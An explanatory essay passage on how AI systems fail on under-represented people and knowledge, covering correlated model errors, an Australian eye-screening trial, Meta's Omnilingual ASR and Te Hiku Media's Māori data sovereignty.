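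Image models have improved since then, but the gap between income groups remains. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports only a slight reduction, and *STAMP* (2026) found that better models gained more accuracy on richer homes than on poorer ones. Much larger training sets may help. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, found that training on 100 billion examples brought little further gain on common Western-centred tests but a larger gain on culturally diverse tasks.

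Some of the apparent errors come from the test's labels. One photograph from Malawi shows charcoal, which the family uses to clean their teeth, but its label is "toothpaste". A system that correctly answers "charcoal" gets no credit. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that an average of 38% of images per category had labels that didn't match the object shown, as judged by GPT-4o.

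Nwatu and colleagues then searched the photographs using descriptions of what things are for, such as "an object that provides a place to sleep", instead of names such as "bed". The gap between richer and poorer homes in the share of correct images found shrank by a median of 6 percentage points for one model and 11 for another. The searches also found fewer correct images overall, so part of the improvement might have come from doing worse on richer homes. But when the researchers combined the name with the purpose, results improved markedly for poorer homes and worsened only slightly for richer ones. The model was the same throughout, so the improvement can't be due to its training data, and some of the gap came from a narrow set of categories.

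Whether the rest of the gap is brittleness depends on how well people would do. A British shopper might not recognise the Nepalese soap either, but a Nepalese shopper would. For a system sold worldwide, the fair comparison is with a competent person who knows homes like the one in the picture. Neither study included that comparison.

### False alarms at an eye clinic

A frequently repeated medical example is much less clear. *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* (Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Australian eye-screening tool produced many false positives among Aboriginal patients. It says the tool, which was trained only on data from Chinese clinics, likely failed to allow for differences in retinal pigmentation. A picture caption in the article gives the same explanation without the word "likely".

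The details match a trial by Scheetz, Koca and colleagues (2021), in *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Their system looked for diabetic damage to the retina serious enough to need a specialist. It correctly cleared 91.5% of patients without such damage at two Melbourne hospitals, but only 70.0% at three Aboriginal clinics in Perth. It missed very few patients with the damage in either city.

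The trial was small, and its percentages imply nine false alarms among 30 Aboriginal-clinic patients without serious damage. Seven of the nine came from the only clinic in the trial that used a Topcon Maestro camera, where the system cleared 8 of 15 such patients. At the other two Aboriginal clinics, it cleared 13 of 15 (87%), close to the hospitals' figure.

Scheetz and colleagues thought the camera was the less likely cause, because the system had also done slightly worse on Indigenous patients in an earlier test with a different camera. But the clinic that used the Topcon camera was also a walk-in eye clinic, so its patients may have had more eye problems of other kinds. Many of the misclassified photographs were of poor quality, with shadows from eyelashes or irregularities in the lens. Scheetz and colleagues wrote only that pigmentation "may have some impact".

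Another system did well with similar patients. In *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, Chia, Hersch and colleagues (2023) tested a system trained on 2.3 million photographs, using images of 864 Aboriginal patients in Perth, all taken with a Topcon Maestro. The system cleared 95.1% of eyes without significant disease and caught 98.0% of those with it, while a retina specialist caught 87.1%. Those figures exclude unreadable photographs. When the researchers counted these as referrals, the share of healthy eyes cleared fell to 91.7%. The two systems differ in too many ways to show that broader training made the difference, but this result shows that a system can screen Aboriginal patients with this camera model without a high rate of false alarms.

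Even if pigmentation did cause the false alarms, the problem would be a narrow sample of eyes, not a narrow idea of knowledge. Developers could correct it with more photographs from Aboriginal clinics, but more photographs would not correct the error of labelling charcoal as toothpaste.

### When two systems make the same mistake

People often guard against errors by asking a second system to check the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how much this helps. If two systems are wrong at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

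share of cases where both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose one system is wrong on 10% of cases and the other on 5%. In 10,000 cases, the better system makes 500 errors. The table shows how many of those errors the weaker system would expose by answering correctly.

| Relation between the errors | Both wrong | Errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 50 | 450 |
| Moderately correlated (ρ = 0.3) | 246 | 254 |
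| Greatest possible overlap | 500 | 0 |

The systems are equally accurate in every row, so testing each one separately would not reveal the difference. Choosing models from different families may not help much either. When Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge the same claims, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family. But with either kind of pair, about 9% of the false claims were accepted by both models.

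Shared failures matter most to people who can't go elsewhere. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) described a job applicant whom every company rejects because they all use similar screening software. They measured shared failure by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. That ratio is about 5 in the table's middle row.

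Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of simple models on census and credit records to test whether shared data raises the ratio. In some sets, all the models were trained on the same people's records, while in others each model was trained on different people from the same population. Sharing records usually raised the ratio. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. In one experiment, models trained only on photographs of celebrities failed the same people more often than models built on a shared model pretrained on far more images. The researchers suggested that the wider training had kept the models from learning quirks of the smaller collection, which would be a case of breadth making systems less brittle.

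These failures were all classification errors, not actual rejections. They also clustered more strongly on individuals than on racial groups, so every system can misclassify the same person even if that person isn't in a group that anyone thought to check.

### Whether shared gaps explain shared errors

Different language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

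Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. Uniformity had an advantage in a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person. When all the firms used one model, hired applicants tended to get jobs they preferred, because the same few people received many offers and could choose among them.

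Models may fail on the same questions because they have learned from much the same text. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found little diversity among models from 20 providers and suggested that their training data and methods were converging, but did not test that explanation. Another possible cause is difficulty, since systems with quite different training can all fail a hard question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed the same 17, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. Mathematics problems depend little on culture, so leaving out some people's experience is unlikely to explain these failures.

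A test of Colombian law comes closer to the critics' concern, because most earlier tests of legal knowledge covered American law in English. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. The usual problem was therefore that many models chose the same plausible wrong answer, even though at least one model had the relevant knowledge. Manrique and colleagues did not run a matching test on American law, so the 87% figure is not evidence that shared errors are more common on Colombian law.

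### Dreyfus on knowing what matters

Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, when programs consisted of facts and rules, and he developed his case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). To cope with a new situation, a person has to notice the few facts that matter among countless others. Suppose a dinner guest sees the host glance at the clock and gets up to leave. A programmer could write a rule for this, but it would fail if the host were timing a cake in the oven. An exception for cakes would need its own exceptions, and the program would need more rules to recognise which exception applied.

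Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and a shared upbringing. Certain things stand out to the guest without any rules, after a lifetime of dinners and with some idea of how it feels to be tired. Dreyfus thought nobody could write this background out in full, because most of it is skill rather than facts. A program without it would break down wherever its designers had not decided in advance what was relevant.

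This was a good prediction about expert systems, and Cyc's decades of hand-written common sense did not refute it. It applies less well to language models, because nobody writes their rules. Dreyfus saw that networks trained on examples were a different case, but he and his brother Stuart argued that a network will generalise as people do only if it relies on the similarities that people consider important. They told a story about an army network that seemed to recognise tanks among trees but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The story may be a legend, but the pneumonia detector that relied on differences between hospitals made the same kind of mistake.

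By November 2026, the best models had mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, which shows that a system without a body can work out what matters in some unfamiliar settings. Dreyfus's defenders can answer that everything relevant to those games was on a small grid. He made a similar objection in the 1970s to programs that did well in a "microworld" of toy blocks, arguing that everyday life has no such boundary.

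They can also answer that language models have acquired a human background from the people who wrote their training text. That is plausible, but it gives up much of the original argument, because if a system can acquire enough of the background from records, it doesn't need a body or upbringing of its own. It then matters whose background the records contain. A model trained on accounts of thousands of dinners in Boston and very few in Kathmandu might misjudge when a guest in Kathmandu should leave.

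Open-ended work gives Dreyfus more support. In Epoch AI's tests, the leading models struggled to identify the most important findings, the sort of failure he predicted. But a new employee, who has a body, might also struggle until they knew the organisation. A better test would compare two models with the same training on text, one of which had also spent a long time controlling a robot among people. If both were equally good at judging when a guest should leave, a body would look unnecessary for that skill.

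### Narrow systems that cope and broad ones that don't

A system can be narrow without being brittle, or brittle without being narrow.

| | Copes when conditions change | Loses much of its performance |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A program trained only on abstract games, which quickly masters new ones but knows nothing about any culture | The image systems of 2019, which labelled Nepalese soap as food |
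| Broad | A farm adviser that uses both laboratory results and farmers' experience, and still gives sound advice in an unusually wet year | A chatbot that can describe marriage customs in forty countries but changes its answer about one of them when the user rewords the question |

Only the image systems are real, but two of the invented examples have close counterparts. GPT-6 Astra mastered games that contain no cultural material, although its training on human writing had given it knowledge of culture. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often changed its answer when a survey question was reworded, and other 2026 models had learned a good deal about other countries' values. The farm adviser is the kind of system that critics of narrowness want.

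A system's place in the table depends on the task. The game-playing program would move to the right-hand column if asked to help settle a family's dispute over land, which requires knowledge it lacks. Adding breadth does not always help. The chatbot already has the facts about marriage customs, so more facts of the same kind may not make its answers steadier. More varied data can even make a system perform worse, as adding a second hospital's X-rays sometimes did.

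If a system failed less often after training on the missing material, the extra training alone might explain the improvement. To test whether narrowness was the cause, researchers would also need to train a second copy of the system on an equal amount of ordinary data. If that copy improved just as much, the system had only needed more training.

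## Ways to widen what AI takes in, and reasons to withhold

*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, tested whether missing data was making a speech-to-text model fail. Existing recordings mostly contain people reading aloud in good studio conditions, so the project collected new recordings of ordinary, often noisy talk. It trained two copies of the model, only one of them with the new recordings, and compared them on 13 languages for which other recordings already existed. On ordinary talk, the copy trained without the new recordings got 39.5% of characters wrong, and the copy trained with them got 11.5% wrong. Native speakers follow such talk easily, so narrow data had made the model brittle, and broader data removed most of the problem.

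Collecting more data is the most direct way to widen what AI takes in. Communities can also build and own AI tools, and some researchers want to redesign AI around other ideas of knowledge. But some people whose knowledge is missing have good reasons to withhold it.

### Speech recognition for 1,600 languages

Omnilingual ASR, which Meta released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recogniser had covered before. Most of its training needs no transcripts. The training program hides short stretches of a recording, and the model has to tell what belongs in each gap apart from 100 decoys taken from the same recording. To do this well, it has to learn how the sounds of speech fit together. Meta's models trained this way on 4.3 million hours of speech, then learned to transcribe from a much smaller amount of speech with transcripts.

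Meta commissioned new recordings in 348 languages through local organisations, which recruited and paid native speakers. It aimed for ten hours per language from ten people. The speakers answered open questions, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many casual acquaintances. One speaker began by imagining life as a bird and ended up describing how the local birds nest. The collection therefore contains some local knowledge, but only by chance, because Meta made it to teach a model what each language sounds like.

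Keren and colleagues measured errors by counting the wrong, missing and extra characters and dividing the total by the length of the correct transcript. The best model had an error rate below 10% in 236 of the 249 languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed speech and 841 of the 881 with 10 to 50 hours, but in only 195 of the 546 with less than 10 hours.

A community can also add a language that Meta left out by supplying a few recordings with transcripts. The model uses these while it transcribes, so it doesn't need retraining. In a test on 32 languages withheld from training, the error rate was 14.4% with ten such examples, compared with 26.3% for the best model without examples. Without examples, a model misspelled the German "was kommt als nächstes" as "vas komt als nekstes", which is close to how it sounds. The Decoder's *Meta's Omnilingual ASR brings speech recognition to 1600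 languages* reports Meta's estimate that this method could in theory reach more than 5,400 languages.

*WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, had less encouraging results. It used recordings of people describing pictures in their own words in 19 African languages, and Meta had trained its models on all 19. The test counted wrong words, which is a harsher measure than counting wrong characters. If one character in ten is wrong and the mistakes fall at random, only 59% of five-letter words come out right (0.9⁵). The table compares Meta's largest model as released with a smaller version that Olufemi and colleagues trained further on each language.

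| Language | Word errors, largest model as released | Word errors, smaller model trained on the language |
|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 21.8% | 11.7% |
| Luganda | 31.9% | 11.2% |
| Akan | 47.2% | 29.2% |
| Wolaytta | 85.2% | 36.6% |
| Ikposo | 84.3% | 69.2% |
| Average of all 19 | 52.3% | 31.5% |

The further training used between 25 and 190 hours of speech per language. In the seven languages where Olufemi and colleagues tried the ten-example method instead, word error rates were on average 19 percentage points higher than after full training. Training on the other 18 languages made the model 6 to 47 points worse at the one left out than it had been before. A community that wants a dependable tool will therefore probably need to record and transcribe many hours of its own speech, and the Ikposo result suggests that even 82 hours may not be enough.

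Keren and colleagues report that health workers in Nigeria already use the system to transcribe Hausa in community clinics. Olufemi and colleagues warn that error rates in the languages they tested, which did not include Hausa, are too high for healthcare without further checks.

Meta's method needs transcripts, so Keren and colleagues also excluded languages without an established writing system. They left out the roughly 150 sign languages in the standard list of the world's languages too, because these have no speech to recognise.

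Meta released more accurate speech recognition models in December 2025, along with versions that accept recordings of any length, according to PyPI's *Omnilingual ASR Modeling Library*. It followed in March 2026 with a translation system for more than 1,600 languages, described in *Omnilingual MT* (Costa-jussà and Dale, 2026). Costa-jussà and Dale found that general-purpose models can often understand a poorly supported language but frequently fail to write it faithfully. They describe only understanding as close to solved, although their own models write coherently in many more languages. An outsider may therefore be able to read what a village elder said before the elder can get a good answer in the village's language.

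### A Māori radio station that kept its recordings

Te Hiku Media is a charitable media and technology organisation in the far north of New Zealand that belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes. It built a speech recogniser for te reo Māori, the Māori language, without giving its data to a large company. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, its archive holds about 1,000 hours of Māori speakers, recorded over more than 30 years. Contributors gave full consent and still own their material. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) reports that Te Hiku also requested extra audio clips.

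*Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) reports that the system is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech, so its error rate more than doubles when speakers use both languages. Comparing these figures with Meta's would require testing both systems on the same recordings. Still, 1,000 hours is far less than Meta's 4.3 million, so a community can get a useful tool for one language without collecting data on Meta's scale.

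Large technology companies then tried to buy the rights to Te Hiku's data, but it refused. Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* quotes Peter-Lucas Jones, now Te Hiku's chief executive, explaining why. Jones recalled that people had beaten the language out of their grandparents, and said, "now they want to sell our language back to us as a service." He also objected on practical grounds, telling the NZ Herald (2024) that no proficient Māori speakers were involved in creating the global companies' tools and that those companies accepted a much lower standard of pronunciation.

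Te Hiku releases its tools under what it calls a kaitiakitanga licence, from the Māori word for guardianship. The Spinoff reports that the licence forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. Te Hiku also runs a transcription website with its own version of the licence. Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License*, guardianship of a recording stays with whoever submitted it. That person may let Te Hiku use the recording to improve the service if the customs attached to the material allow it. According to ITU, outside partners must also accept the licence, and every product must benefit Māori people. Meta, by contrast, lets anyone use its models and its commissioned recordings, including for profit.

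Independence costs money, and little of it has come from the communities themselves. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Te Hiku's larger project, Papa Reo, as a seven-year programme, funded by a New Zealand government ministry, to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech tools. A separate project has made a synthetic Māori voice modelled on a speaker named Katipa. Keegan, one of its researchers, wants Katipa's three iwi to be the voice's guardians instead of the university. But the voice runs on computing power that a company donated for one year, after which somebody will have to pay for it.

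### Who has authority over data

Te Hiku's licence is a practical form of Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves, their lands and their knowledge. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, set out what this requires in 2019 in the CARE principles:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of the data.
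- **Authority to control:** they should decide how others collect, store and use it.
- **Responsibility:** people who work with the data should be able to show how their work supports those it came from.
- **Ethics:** the rights and wellbeing of Indigenous peoples should be the main concern at every stage, including later uses that nobody had planned.

The alliance wrote CARE to complement FAIR, an older set of principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A database of plant medicines that anyone can download could satisfy FAIR completely, even if the people who supplied the remedies had no say in its release. The University of Waikato's resource list *Indigenous AI* summarises the alliance's position on AI as a call for Indigenous leadership, transparency, ethical safeguards and impact assessments.

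The main difference between CARE and ordinary consent is that CARE treats some knowledge as belonging to a group. Suppose 40 people share a family history and one of them signs a form letting a company train AI on it. The company has a valid signature, but the other 39 people had no say. Shedlock, interviewed by The Spinoff, made this point about Māori families and tribes, whose information is "inherently collective".

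Group authority can also be unfair to individuals. A council might stop a woman from publishing her own life story, or sell recordings that half the community wanted to keep private. The CARE principles call for Indigenous peoples to decide, but don't specify which body should decide for them or how it should treat members who disagree. Communities have to settle both questions themselves, and a company in a hurry may be tempted to deal with whoever agrees to its request.

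### Starting from other foundations

Te Hiku changed who controls a speech recogniser, but the recogniser still does a familiar job. The Abundant Intelligences programme, which runs from March 2023 to February 2029, aims to change what AI systems are designed to do. It grew out of the argument that AI rests on too narrow an idea of knowledge. The Eastern Door's *Making space for Indigenous AI* puts the programme's Canadian research grant at almost 23 million dollars. On the programme's website, Lewis and colleagues list 13 universities and research institutes and 8 community organisations as participants. Shared equally, the grant would give each of them about 180,000 dollars a year, which is very little for building AI systems from scratch.

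The programme has three lines of work. Integrations looks for ways to combine Indigenous knowledge with the methods of AI researchers. Imaginaries produces speculative designs for future systems, and Intelligences builds prototypes that apply Indigenous ideas to technical problems. All three run throughout, but the main focus moves from one to the next every two years and reaches Intelligences only in March 2027.

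Local groups called Pods do most of the research with nearby communities. Concordia University's *A new research program led by Concordia is Indigenizing artificial intelligence* lists five bases for them: Western University and the University of Lethbridge in Canada, Bard College and the University of Hawai'i–West Oahu in the United States, and Massey University in New Zealand. Te Hiku co-hosts the New Zealand Pod. The Pods bring elders and language keepers together with engineers, and one of their research questions is how to build a rigorous system from very little data. That question follows from the programme's ethics, because asking communities for material yields far less than scraping the internet.

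The programme's output so far consists mainly of plans, papers and meetings. After its main paper appeared in late 2024, Jason Edward Lewis told The Eastern Door that the team had spent most of the previous year hiring staff, writing policies and "putting the plumbing in place". Abundant Intelligences Aotearoa, the New Zealand group, lists only one event under its activities, in November 2024. Neither these accounts nor the programme's website describes a working AI system with measured results. Some of the same researchers had earlier described a prototype, the app that names objects in Hawaiian, but the larger claim that a different foundation would make AI more competent remains untested, partly because prototypes were always scheduled for late in the programme.

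### Which gaps each approach can fill

If a model can give an answer but seldom does, none of these remedies is needed, because a user can ask for alternatives or give the model documents to read. The table covers the harder cases.

| What is missing | Collecting more | Community-owned tools | Other foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that people speak but have not written down | Yes, if the language has an established script | Yes, including material people won't give to outsiders | Not without recordings |
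| Skill, sensation and familiarity | Only what people can say about them | Only what people can say, but the tool can point users to practitioners | Perhaps, but nobody has shown how |
| First-hand accounts that others outweigh | Partly, since they remain a small share of the data | Yes in the community's own tool, but not in other companies' chatbots | Perhaps, by changing which accounts developers value |
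| Knowledge that developers don't count as knowledge | No | Yes, if the community also judges the answers | This is the aim, but it is untested |

Community ownership covers the most rows, but only for people who use the community's tool. A farmer in another country who asks a commercial chatbot about lakes will get the same answer as before, unless the community also shares something with the chatbot's developer.

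### The case for recording now

When an elder dies, their unrecorded knowledge is lost, and no later improvement in AI can bring it back. Te Hiku's history is a strong argument for recording early. Its broadcasters made radio programmes for listeners decades before anyone thought of training a speech recogniser on them. If they had thrown the tapes away, Te Hiku would have had far less material to withhold from buyers. Another archive, Ngā Taonga Sound & Vision, is collecting the stories and distinctive dialect of the same northern region (Husband, 2026, *Voices of the Ancestors Preserved Through New Tai Tokerau Archive Collection*).

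Keren and colleagues argue in *Omnilingual ASR* that choosing not to build tools for small languages also harms people. Without speech recognition, nobody can search an oral archive except by listening to it, and younger speakers may gradually switch to languages that work on their phones. The first harm is certain and the second is plausible, but school and work may give young people stronger reasons to switch, and the paper does not measure how much difference a dictation tool would make.

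Lewis gives a more defensive reason for taking part. The Eastern Door quotes him as saying that AI is going to happen anyway, and that ignoring it would turn out badly for Indigenous people. He would rather "create our own table" than fight for a place at someone else's.

### The case for refusing

Recording can also separate knowledge from its context. Shedlock told The Spinoff that the meaning of knowledge changes when nobody from the community vouches for it. A chatbot normally presents an elder's advice in the same voice as everything else.

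Some communities also restrict who may hear certain things, and when. A story might belong to one family, or be told only in one season. A chatbot that has learned the story will tell it to anyone who asks, so adding it to the training data breaks the rule even if every word is accurate.

Another concern is who profits. Meta's partners pay a speaker once for an hour of talk, but any company may use the recording in a paid service indefinitely. Keren and colleagues acknowledge that payment does not settle the matter, since poor people may feel pressured to take part. They also acknowledge that others could use the same technology for surveillance. In *Digital Colonisation 2.0*, Husband (June 2026) reported warnings from Māori experts that AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger protections.

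Refusal protects the community's control but puts the language at some risk. If fluent speakers withhold good recordings, a global company may still release a Māori voice based on whatever it can find, and learners will copy its poor pronunciation, which is what Jones complained about. Refusal also harms people who had no part in the decision, such as a grandchild in a distant city who has no one to learn from.

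### Terms that both might accept

Some people want to record knowledge now because they fear it will die with its holders. Others refuse because they fear losing control of it permanently. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded or cleanly remove one story from a trained model. But a community can record its elders this year, keep the only copies and decide in ten years whether any AI system may use them. This gives up very little of what either side wants, though it requires secure storage and funding.

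When a community does share, it can limit the purpose. A 2024 release about Te Hiku from RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, sets out four conditions for access to recordings:

- Nobody may profit from the access.
- It covers only material that has already been broadcast and carries no restrictions.
- Nobody may rebroadcast or reuse the recordings beyond what the parties agreed.
- A review must check whether the tools have become better at handling dialect and at transcribing names no longer in use.

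The last condition is unusual because it requires that the community get a better tool in return for its recordings.

Fluent users should also judge a tool before the public relies on it. In October 2026, Catherine Greenwood, who chairs New Zealand's sign language board, asked whether Deaf people had been involved in AI products that use the language, and whether the signs were right. *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (Dalton-Reedy, 2026) reports that the board considers mistakes especially dangerous in hospitals and courts. Large companies can work this way when they choose to. *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, 2026) describes a project by Google and the Māori Language Commission to improve how the map pronounces place names. Place names are an easy case, though, because they are already public and a speaker can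 quickly hear whether the map gets them right.

For more sensitive material, a chatbot could look up records on a server that the community controls instead of learning them in training. If the community later withdrew a record, the chatbot could no longer use it in new answers, although copies of old answers would remain. The server could also label each record with the name of the person who vouches for it and the place where the advice applies, which would preserve some of the context that training tends to remove.

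All these terms work only if anyone who breaks them can be caught. Because the leading companies keep their training data secret, a community may never find out that a model was trained on its recordings. A company that wanted communities to trust its promises could let an independent auditor search its data for their material. Some knowledge would still stay out, because its holders do not want it recorded on any terms. A chatbot asked about it should say that it does not know and, if the community agrees, tell the user whom to ask.
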